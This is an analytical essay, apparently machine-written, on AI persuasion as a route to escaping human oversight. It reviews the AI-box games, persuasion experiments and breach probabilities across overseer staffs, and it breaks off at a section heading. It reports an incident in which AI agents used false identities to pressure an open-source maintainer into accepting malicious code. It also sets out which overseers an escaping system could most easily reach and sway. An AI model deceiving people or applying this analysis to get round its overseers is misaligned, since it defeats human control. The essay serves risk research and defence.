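# How the most susceptible overseer affects the risk from AI persuasion

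## Why one compliant person can be enough

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system's words, images or conduct to change what people think or do. Researchers have mostly studied its effects on citizens and consumers, but it also matters for controlling AI systems, because the restrictions on those systems depend partly on people. A company that runs a capable AI system usually blocks its access to some networks, accounts and files, but some staff can loosen those limits. For example, an engineer can hand over credentials, a reviewer can approve code the system has written, a security analyst can dismiss an alert about it, and a manager can sign off on its release.

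An overseer is a person whose job gives them some power to restrict, approve or release what an AI system does. A breach occurs when a restriction on the system fails because a person did what the system asked, even if they didn't know that the request came from an AI system or that granting it would loosen a restriction. A system can also get out through a software flaw without anyone's help, but that is an ordinary computer security problem.

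Compliance means doing the requested act, and an overseer can comply without being persuaded or be persuaded without complying. One may come to agree that the system deserves internet access and still refuse to grant it, because the rules forbid it and a colleague would notice. Another may grant it without having any opinion, because the request looked routine. Large experiments on AI persuasion have mostly measured opinion. For example, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested 19 AI models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was a leading model, suggests that some professed beliefs mainly signal group membership, and that these are probably easier to change and less consequential than the beliefs that guide a person's actions. A shift of several points on an opinion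 scale therefore does not translate into any known probability that someone will hand over a password.

### The claim and its conditions

An approach is one attempt to get one person to comply, and a person's susceptibility is the probability that they comply with one approach of a given kind. The claim under test is that if any one of many people can cause a breach, their average resistance is a poor guide to whether a breach will happen. Suppose an office has a hundred overseers, of whom ninety-nine would always refuse and one would always agree. A system that approached all hundred would be certain to succeed, even though a test of the whole office would find only 1% compliance.

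Real staffs do not divide so neatly, and how misleading the average is depends on quantities that the example assumes. People certainly differ. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher at AISI explained that how persuasive an argument is depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the context in which they read it. But it is much less clear how widely overseers differ in their readiness to do something forbidden.

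The claim also depends on three conditions. First, one person must have enough power to cause the breach alone. If a release takes two signatures, persuading the more susceptible signatory is not enough. Second, the system must be able to reach that person. An overseer who works with the system all day is easier to reach than one who reads logs after the fact, and a system with open internet access can write to people its operators never thought of as overseers. Third, once the person agrees, the act must take effect before anyone stops it. A colleague who reports the request can prevent the breach, as can a delay long enough for someone to reverse the decision.

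A stronger version of the claim is that human weakness sets a minimum for the total risk. If a system has a 1% chance of talking someone into switching off the safeguards, then no improvement in the safeguards can bring the risk from an attempt below 1%. This minimum exists only if the first condition holds and the person can switch off every other safeguard. One reply is that safeguards can change how often attempts occur, because a system that loses something by failing, or gains something by not trying, may never make an attempt with a 1% chance of success. That works only for systems that weigh consequences in this way, and a 1% chance may still be the best option such a system has.

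### The AI-box experiments

The argument predates the language models that now make it practically important. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was arguing with people who wanted to keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers. They said they could always refuse to let it out. He proposed to test this with the AI-box experiment, in which he would play the AI and a volunteer would play the "gatekeeper" guarding it. The two would type in a private chat for at least two hours, and a gatekeeper who kept the AI in would receive $10.

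The first two games had almost no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote a protocol for future games and reported that he had followed its rules for the AI player in the first two. Under the protocol, only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and the gatekeeper has the recognised right to do so. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up and may not consult friends or demand that the AI face a committee. The AI player may not offer money or anything else of value outside the game. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count.

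Under these rules, all three conditions hold from the start: one person has the power, the AI has guaranteed access to that person, and nobody else can intervene. The game therefore tests only whether this particular gatekeeper will comply. Yudkowsky observed that under lax security a real AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone", a possibility that matters a good deal for a large staff, but he excluded it from the game unless the players agreed otherwise. He also listed variants with several gatekeepers and left them for others to run.

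Yudkowsky played the AI against two gatekeepers in 2002, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, the second game for $20. Both let the AI out. He later played three more games for much larger sums, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, so gatekeepers released the AI in three of his five games.

Five games would be weak evidence even if the gatekeepers had been chosen at random. Three releases in five give a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, of about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were also far from a random sample. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them, and the later opponents came forward with money. It is hard to tell which way this selection biases the result, since volunteers may be unusually stubborn or unusually curious.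 The gatekeeper who lost the third game wrote afterwards that he had played out of interest in the method and had meant to be indifferent to the stakes. Tuxedage, who played the AI in later games that did not involve Yudkowsky, chose the highest bidders as gatekeepers in one round and lost both games. One of those games had stakes of $300 to play and $750 if the AI player won. Gatekeepers with that much money at stake have a reason to hold out that is unrelated to AI.

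Yudkowsky kept the transcripts of the games private so that sceptics could not read them and conclude that they would have resisted. As a result, outsiders cannot judge what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether it would persuade someone with a real job to lose. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do count against the belief that a person who has firmly resolved to refuse will always refuse, and even a single exception is relevant where one compliant person is enough. However, the games do not show how common such exceptions are.

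### The AISI incident

Evidence involving a real AI system and people who had not volunteered for a game came in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in which AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet towards real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

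In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where a maintainer decides which outside changes to accept. The agent submitted the code under a false identity, supported it under another, and pressed the maintainer to approve it. It also contacted people directly to get them to run harmful code. The maintainer refused, the other serious attempts also failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

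The maintainer had help from a stranger, whom Reuters (2026) identified as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir had found the project while looking for work to put on his résumé, and he posted a public warning about the code. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied that he had misread it, and he told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He then ran the code in an isolated environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), consulted Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and stood by the warning. The agent gained nothing from temporarily lowering his confidence, though a study that surveyed Demir halfway through the exchange might have recorded that as successful persuasion.

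By the definitions above, this was not a breach, because the agents did not break out of the sealed environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. Nor was the maintainer an overseer, because the maintainer's task was to protect a piece of software. But the maintainer's position was much like an overseer's. One person could approve the code, and the agent could reach that person through internet access that AISI had deliberately opened, so the first two conditions held. The agent did not get compliance, as a bystander spoke up and the maintainer never agreed to the change. The agent chose this developer for their supposed access. SC Media reports that it had come to believe, wrongly, that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of a target inside the exercise.

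The attempt's failure is a poor measure of how susceptible people are. Agents acted out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, but some of the 19 actions were not requests to a person. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Only a few people appear to have faced a direct request. If one maintainer in twenty would approve such code, an agent that pressed three of them would still fail about 86% of the time.

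AISI notes several caveats. The testers had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although some agents misbehaved with correct instructions too. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. These caveats affect estimates of how often an AI system will approach someone, which is separate from how likely that person is to agree. AISI judged that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding and were stopped by people's alertness rather than by a technical safeguard. In Mitchell (2026), *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Zain Javed of the security company Citation Cyber similarly urged businesses to add an independent second approver to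 consequential decisions. A security firm has an interest in such advice, but the weakness he describes, approval by a single person, is the first condition of the claim.

### The dispute over persuasion as a route to loss of control

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that many of the ways an AI takeover could most plausibly happen, and happen soonest, depend heavily on superhuman skill at manipulating people, whereas many people in AI safety, by Linch's account, regard persuasion as one thing among many to track. Linch concedes that strong laboratory results have so far had little effect outside the lab, and now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research. *Risks from AI persuasion* puts the threat lower, at perhaps a tenth of that from standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue aims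 their makers did not intend. That estimate covers persuasion as a separate problem, largely through its effects on society. It doesn't measure the risk from manipulated overseers, since according to the essay almost every alignment failure would probably involve some deception. The essay's evolutionary argument is more relevant to overseers. Humans evolved among others who stood to gain by manipulating them, so brief contact with an untrusted party should seldom lead anyone to do something important. This is a reason to think people are generally hard to manipulate, but it could be correct even if one overseer in several hundred were an exception.

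## What AI persuasion tests measure and report

Researchers usually measure AI persuasion by asking participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI model instructed to argue for it, and then rate it again. A control group gives both ratings without a persuasive conversation, because answers can drift a little when people rate the same statement twice. The average effect is the difference between the two groups' mean final ratings, in percentage points. If people who talked with the model finish at 58 on average and the control group finishes at 48, the effect is 10 points.

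*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the AISI study of 19 models, which followed this design with adults in the UK. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges over nine minutes. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. People who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved less, by 6.1 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial effect. The developers' training and the instructions in the prompt affected persuasiveness more than the size of the model did. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive.

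The study's test of personalisation is its most direct evidence on differences between people. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age, gender and party. This added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. If different people needed very different arguments, and if these facts revealed which, tailoring should have helped more. But the result is little evidence about whether some people are more easily persuaded by any argument. A very suggestible participant would change their rating a lot with or without tailoring, so the comparison would not identify that person.

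### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether AI can persuade people better than skilled human persuaders can. The 6,923 participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI model. The human persuaders in the first three experiments included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

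| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it by 4.1 points. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups,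 persuasion was closely correlated with the number of claims, whether or not the claims were true.

An organisation could impose similar limits on what its AI systems send to overseers. On these figures the gain would be modest, because the limits cut an effect of about 14 points by about 4 and left the AI as persuasive as a coached champion debater. It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond policy arguments. Someone deciding whether to approve an unusual request isn't necessarily weighing claims, and might respond more to time pressure or to who appears to be asking.

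Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the AI's lead over humans across 49 overlapping subgroups, based on 14 participant characteristics. The lead was statistically significant in 45 subgroups, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two characteristics clearly affected its size. It was larger among people who initially disagreed more with the statement, perhaps partly because they had more room to move toward agreement, and among people who knew less about the issue.

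This finding concerns the AI's lead over human persuaders, which is an awkward measure of susceptibility. A group persuaded equally easily by humans and by AI would show no lead, however large both effects were. The study is more informative about differences between persuaders, because it estimates a separate effect for each human persuader. None of these 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average effect. For the people being persuaded, the study compares groups rather than individuals.

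### Tests of what people do

In the fourth experiment, participants talked about Save the Children with either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The headline finding that AI was more than three times as effective comes from this comparison.

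An overseer's decision is usually yes or no, so the share of people who gave anything is more relevant than the size of their gifts. That share was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts among those who gave.

The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading is an important limit on persuasion in an election, where the vote may be months away, but it offers little protection where someone can hand over access during the conversation.

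Google DeepMind has tested a wider range of acts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets round or weakens a person's ability to reason, as opposed to persuasion by evidence and sound argument. About a third of participants talked with a model that was given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked with a model that was given the same goal but told only not to deceive. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

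The topics were public policy, investments and nutritional supplements. After recording their final opinions, participants could take two actions on each topic, one that cost nothing immediately and one that involved their bonus. On policy, they could sign a petition or give to a campaign group; on investments, they could ask to see a financial adviser or stake money on their chosen investment; and on supplements, they could ask to see a health adviser or pay for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

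The AI changed opinions in all three areas but had a detectable effect on only two of the six actions. On public policy, both versions of the model got more people to sign the petition than the cards did, but there was no significant difference in donations. On investments, more people staked money, but requests for advice did not rise significantly. On supplements, the manipulative version changed more people's minds, but there was no significant difference in either action.

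More manipulation did not reliably mean more success either. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies with instructions to use them and 8.8% without, but its effects were similar either way. Counting tactics alone would therefore have poorly predicted how many people would comply.

Akbulut and colleagues found that every outcome differed between at least two of the three countries, and India usually differed from the other two. This is evidence that results from one population may not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence that the countries differ in susceptibility to AI, because the comparison combined people from the different versions of the experiment. Participants in one country may be more willing to revise an answer or spend a bonus, regardless of what they have just read.

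The smallest experiment by far, reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to measuring compliance as an overseer's employer would understand it. It studied romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters build an emotional bond before asking for money. The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the seventh day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI got 46% to comply and the human partners got 18%.

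With 22 people, those rates mean that about ten complied with the AI's request and four with the humans'. Taken separately, the results are consistent with true rates of roughly 24% to 68% for the AI and 5% to 40% for the humans. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for one app over the other. Ten other volunteers had dropped out, and the human partners were university staff with six hours' training rather than professional fraudsters.

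Even so, the study measures whether people did what their partner asked, after a relationship long enough to build some trust. Gressel and colleagues made two requests of each participant, so the study could show whether the same people tend to comply with both. Such a pattern would be direct evidence of lasting differences in susceptibility, but the rates of 46% and 18% are totals and don't show whether it occurred.

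### Whether people respond alike

None of these results shows a small group of people who are far easier to persuade than everyone else, and there is a serious argument against expecting one. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that people with very different politics move a little towards persuasive information, by similar amounts. When Democrats and Republicans read the same evidence on an issue, both shift in the same direction and end up about as far apart as before. Coppock drew on a series of randomised experiments and found little sign of the "backfire" effect, in which people shown unwelcome evidence become more convinced that they were right.

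If this is true of overseers, the average is a much better guide to risk, because there would be no especially susceptible person for an AI system to find. This is the strongest empirical objection to concentrating on extreme cases, because it rests on many experiments and the AI studies are broadly consistent with it. In those studies, personalisation added little, and AI was more persuasive than humans in almost every subgroup.

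*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) offers further support from real election campaigns. Participants in the US, Canada and Poland talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, people who talked with the model supporting Kamala Harris were 3.1 points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked with the one supporting Donald Trump. Harris and Trump supporters shifted by similar amounts, though perhaps for different reasons. The conversations mainly changed the preferences of opponents and made existing supporters more likely to vote.

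The rating scale probably explains some of the large differences that the voter study did find between people. Among Trump supporters who were less than certain to vote, the choice of model made a difference of 4.0 points to their stated likelihood of voting. Among those who had already given their likelihood as 100%, the difference was 0.8. Harris supporters showed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a ceiling effect, since someone at 100 can't go any higher. In Canada, supporters of Mark Carney who began at 100 became slightly less likely to vote after a conversation in his favour, as one might expect when their ratings could only stay the same or fall. These figures therefore don't show that committed voters are hard to influence.

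In their supplement, Lin and colleagues also use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for combinations of characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. It estimates the average effect among similar people and can show how that estimate changes with characteristics such as age or prior preference. This is a better way to look for uneven responses than testing one subgroup at a time, although the analysis was exploratory and not planned in advance. The method can find only differences associated with something the survey recorded, and each estimate is still an average over similar people. A causal forest fitted to data on political preferences will not identify an overseer who is susceptible because of debt, exhaustion or a grievance against the company.

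Coppock's evidence has the same limitation because it mostly compares groups. If one participant in 500 moved 50 points further than everyone else, the group's mean would rise by only 0.1 points. The margins of error in the contest between AI and expert persuaders were about 1.5 points either way. These experiments can rule out large differences between large groups, but they could miss a few exceptional individuals.

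A more important reply is that the effect of persuasion on rare, serious acts may differ from the small shift it causes in opinion, even if everyone responds to it in the same way. Suppose people's readiness to break a rule follows a bell curve, and they break it only if their readiness is more than three standard deviations above the initial average. About one person in 740 is over that threshold. If an AI system raises everyone's readiness by 0.3 standard deviations, the proportion rises to about one in 290. Nearly everyone still refuses, and the people who newly comply were already close to the threshold.

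So Coppock could be right about how far people move, and the average could still be a poor guide to who complies, because compliance also depends on where people start. The example shows that similar responses to persuasion don't imply similar chances of compliance. Its bell curve and line are invented, so it doesn't show that real overseers differ this much.

There is also direct evidence that AI's effects on opinions can differ from its effects on behaviour. In earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, the two could be uncorrelated, and information-dense conversations, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action. Google DeepMind's supplement results also showed changed opinions but no significant change in behaviour. These findings could be reassuring, since they suggest that a model good at changing opinions may be less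 good at getting people to act. But they also mean that even large opinion studies cannot establish how much compliance varies from person to person.

### Whether laboratory effects carry over to the world

All these experiments paid people to take part, and researchers disagree about what that implies. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI beats human experts in narrow tests but places its overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional, such as a salesperson. Linch bases this estimate mainly on how little AI persuasion seems to have accomplished outside the laboratory. Linch also thinks the donation result sounds more impressive than it is, because the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound.

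Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that laboratory persuasion does not carry over to the real world. Political campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. One campaign had a chatbot text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, none of which reached a sizable real audience.

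Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments remove the hardest part of persuasion, which is getting people's attention. Participants have agreed to read what the model writes, whereas a canvasser has to stop people from closing the door. Participants may also not care much about the issue. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also regards attention as the main bottleneck. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

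The election evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the money went on advertisements rather than conversations, and polls can miss by four points for many reasons. Persuasion that worked might also leave few public traces. The point about attention is more convincing, but it applies much less to overseers than to voters. Engineers who review an AI system's code, and analysts who read its reports, must read its work closely as part of their job, which makes them more like participants in an experiment than voters who get an unwanted text message. Many overseers also work with the same system for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective when people already know and trust the sender.

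The low response rates also matter less when persuading one person is enough. If 1.7% of voters reply and 10% to 20% of those keep talking, about 170 to 340 of every 100,000 people contacted end up in a long conversation. That number is negligible for a campaign that needs a majority, but it might be much more useful to an AI system that could write to 100,000 people and needed one accomplice. Staying in a conversation is still a much smaller step than breaking a rule.

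There is also some evidence that experiments can understate what a model can do. Linch compares two tests based on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments by GPT-4o, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's replies on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile, partly by lying. In some replies, for instance, it posed as a victim of rape. Ethics rules keep most experimenters from allowing that kind of deceit, but they would not bind a system trying to escape its restrictions. The forum's users had asked for arguments, however, so the Zurich result doesn't resolve the objection about attention.

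### Manipulation thresholds in safety frameworks

Regulators and AI companies have begun to treat manipulation as a separate risk, but the rules mostly concern the scale or severity of the harm rather than who is most susceptible. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues note, only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities comes closest to addressing the most susceptible person. It covers vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it protects the vulnerable person from harm. It would not obviously cover an overseer who is unusually trusting or who has come to sympathise with the system.

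The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. This includes attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, who could include an overseer with power over a model's release. Companies set their own risk levels under the Code, and it does not specify whether they should judge a model by its effect on the average decision-maker or on the most easily influenced one.

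In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues extend the tests the company reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework. Their main results are odds ratios for whole groups of participants, which compare how often people changed their minds or acted after talking with the model and after reading the cards.

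OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of 2023 reserved its highest persuasion risk level for models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. By that standard, a model that could persuade only one overseer in a hundred would have fallen far short of the highest level, even if that overseer had the power to release it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks in April 2025.

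## How staff size changes the chance of a breach

If an AI system can get one overseer in a hundred to comply, the danger depends on how many overseers it can approach.

Suppose the system approaches each of n people once. Person i complies with probability pᵢ, and so refuses with probability 1 − pᵢ. If nobody's decision affects anyone else's, the chance that all of them refuse is the product of their individual chances of refusing. The chance that at least one person complies is therefore

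1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If one person's compliance is enough and no colleague intervenes, the chance of a breach is the chance that at least one person complies. When all n staff have the same susceptibility p and respond independently, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, the chance of a breach is about 10% for 10 people, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. It passes 50% at 69 people. Nobody in these examples is unusually susceptible, and a breach becomes likely only because the system can try to persuade so many people. Some of the risk that one might blame on the most susceptible overseer therefore comes from the number of overseers.

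A large staff also limits what training can achieve. If a course halved everyone's susceptibility from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a breach would fall from 63% to 39% for 100 people, but for 1,000 people it would still be above 99%. To keep the chance at 1%, each person's susceptibility would have to be about one in 10,000 for a staff of 100, and about one in 100,000 for a staff of 1,000.

The 1% figure is invented, but some workplace results are close to it. Many companies run phishing tests, sending staff harmless imitations of fraudulent messages and counting who clicks. Verizon (2026) found a 40% higher median click rate in tests by phone call or text than in tests by email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the two rates as 2% and 1.4%. At those rates, the chance that at least one person clicks is 87% in a round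 of 100 calls or texts and 76% in a round of 100 emails. But clicking a link is a much smaller act than handing over access to an AI system, so these rates are weak evidence of how often overseers would comply.

In phishing tests by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, about one email in ten got a user to click a harmful link or open a harmful attachment, but eight organisations in ten had at least one victim. If every email had an independent 10% chance of success, 15 emails per organisation would be enough to produce that result, and an organisation that received 100 would almost always have a victim. If CISA sent many more than 15 to each, the organisations without a victim were probably protected by something the formula leaves out, a factor shared across their staff such as better training or a filter that stopped every copy of the message.

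### Even and uneven staffs

Comparing two staffs of 100 people, each with an average susceptibility of 1%, isolates the effect of differences between people. In the even staff, everyone has a 1% chance of complying with one approach from the system. In the uneven staff, one person has a 50% chance and the other 99 have about 0.505% each. If the system approaches everyone once, the chance that at least one person complies is 63% for the even staff and 70% for the uneven staff.

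If the size of a staff and its members' average chance of refusing are fixed, differences between members can only raise the chance of a breach. Two people who each refuse 99% of the time will both refuse with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. If one of them refuses 98% of the time and the other always refuses, the average is the same, but the probability that both refuse falls to 98%. The same holds for larger staffs because, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, probabilities with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal.

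Both staffs produce one compliant person per round on average, but the even staff's results vary more. Nobody complies in 37% of the even staff's rounds, compared with 30% of the uneven staff's, and two or more people comply in 26%, compared with 24%. One compliant person is enough for a breach, so the even staff's extra rounds with two or more do not make up for its extra rounds with none. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, credit the general result to Wassily Hoeffding: for a given average, the number of successes is most spread out when every trial has the same probability.

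How much inequality in susceptibility can matter depends on the expected number of people who comply, which is the average susceptibility multiplied by the number of staff. The most unequal arrangement concentrates all the susceptibility in one person, up to a limit of 100%. For a staff of 100, the extremes are as follows.

| Average susceptibility | Chance of at least one compliance if all are equal | Chance if susceptibility is as unequal as possible |
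|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.995% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 3% | 95% | 100% |

Inequality among staff can change the chance of a breach most when the expected number is exactly one. However unequal the staff are, the average almost determines that chance when the expected number is well below one, and a breach is likely when it is well above one. The expected number is exactly one in both running examples, so they are a favourable case for the claim that the average misleads.

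If the AI approaches each overseer once, an overseer who is many times more susceptible than their colleagues makes little difference unless their own chance of complying is substantial. For example, if 100 overseers each had a 1% chance of complying, the chance of a breach would be 63.4%. If one had a 10% chance and the other 99 had about 0.91% each, keeping the average at 1%, it would rise only to 63.6%. Tang and Tang give the general condition, which is that the sum of the probabilities predicts the outcome closely if the sum of their squares is much smaller. A person with a 50% chance adds 0.25 to the sum of squares, whereas a person with a 10% chance adds only 0.01.

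The most susceptible person accounts for only part of the risk in the uneven staff. If the organisation removed that person's access, the other 99 would still have a 39% chance of causing at least one breach.

### Staff as random draws

An organisation that has never measured how susceptible its overseers are doesn't know whether they are all equally susceptible. At best, it knows something about the population it hires from. Suppose one person in 100 in that population has a 50% chance of complying and the rest each have a chance of about 0.505%, so the average is again 1%. The organisation picks 100 people at random, and the system approaches each of them once.

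Before anyone knows who was hired, each post has a 1% chance of going to someone who then complies. This combines a 1% chance of hiring a highly susceptible person, who complies half the time, with a 99% chance of hiring someone else, who complies about 0.505% of the time. With 100 independent hires, the chance of at least one compliance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, the same as if everyone in the population had a 1% susceptibility. For any population, however unequal, this chance depends only on the average susceptibility and the number of hires.

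This is consistent with the 70% figure, because the uneven staff is certain to include one highly susceptible person and a random staff is not. About 37% of random staffs would include none, and those have a 40% chance of a breach. Another 37% would include exactly one and have a 70% chance. The rest would include two or more and have a chance of at least 85%. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 63%.

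The result is a serious problem for the claim. Someone estimating the risk across many organisations that hire from the same population would need only the population's average susceptibility, and its extremes would matter only through their effect on that average. But the result fails if the system returns to people who have refused, if it can tell whom to approach, or if something sways several overseers together. It is also less useful to a single organisation, whose actual chance of a breach might be 40% or 85%. Organisations also vet applicants and recruit from particular professions, so the average for the general public may not apply to them.

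The same arithmetic gives the chance that an organisation employs a highly susceptible person. If one person in 100 is of a given type, a randomly chosen staff of n includes at least one such person with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for a team of 10, 63% for a staff of 100 and 95% for a staff of 300. For a type that occurs once in 1,000, a staff of 100 has about a 10% chance. A team of ten probably has neither type. A company with thousands of overseers should assume that it employs some people of both, although employing them does not by itself cause a breach.

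### Which staff count

The n in the formula is the effective staff size, which counts only people who have the power to cause the breach and whom the system can contact. It is usually smaller than the total number of employees. If a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 400 can open a network connection for the AI system and 60 of those 400 see its messages, then n is 60. At 1% each, the chance of a breach is 45%, whereas using all 5,000 employees would give a near certainty. Effective staff size also differs from one restriction to another, because the people who can open a connection may not be those who can approve a release.

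Research on secrecy shows how much the choice of n, the number of people counted, can matter. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, uses 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the chance that a conspiracy leaks in a given year, assuming that one leaker is enough to expose it. Grimes estimated p, each person's yearly chance of leaking, from real scandals. One was the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. Setting n to the agency's staff of about 30,000 gives a p of at least four in a million. Grimes acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew about the programme, and used the larger number to get a low estimate of p. If only 300 people had known, the same calculation would have given about four in 10,000.

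An organisation could make the same error with its own incident records. If it divided its past breaches by its total number of employees, it would get a low susceptibility per person and underestimate the risk from the small group with access. A count of employees can also miss contractors who have the same access, as Snowden did. Likewise, if five people know an administrator's password, an AI system could ask any of the five for it.

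Restricting access is the most direct way to lower n. CISA advises organisations to reduce the number of accounts that can reach critical data, remove privileges that users don't need and limit the sharing of administrative passwords. If the company with 60 relevant overseers let only 10 of them open a connection, the chance of a breach would fall from 45% to 10%.

Restricting access works well on average even if the company does not know who is susceptible. If it kept 10 members of the uneven staff at random and removed everyone else's access, the highly susceptible person would lose access nine times in ten, and the chance of a breach would then be 5%. One time in ten, that person would keep access and the chance would be 52%, but the company would not know it was so exposed. The average is just under 10%, almost the same as for 10 members of the even staff.

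### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

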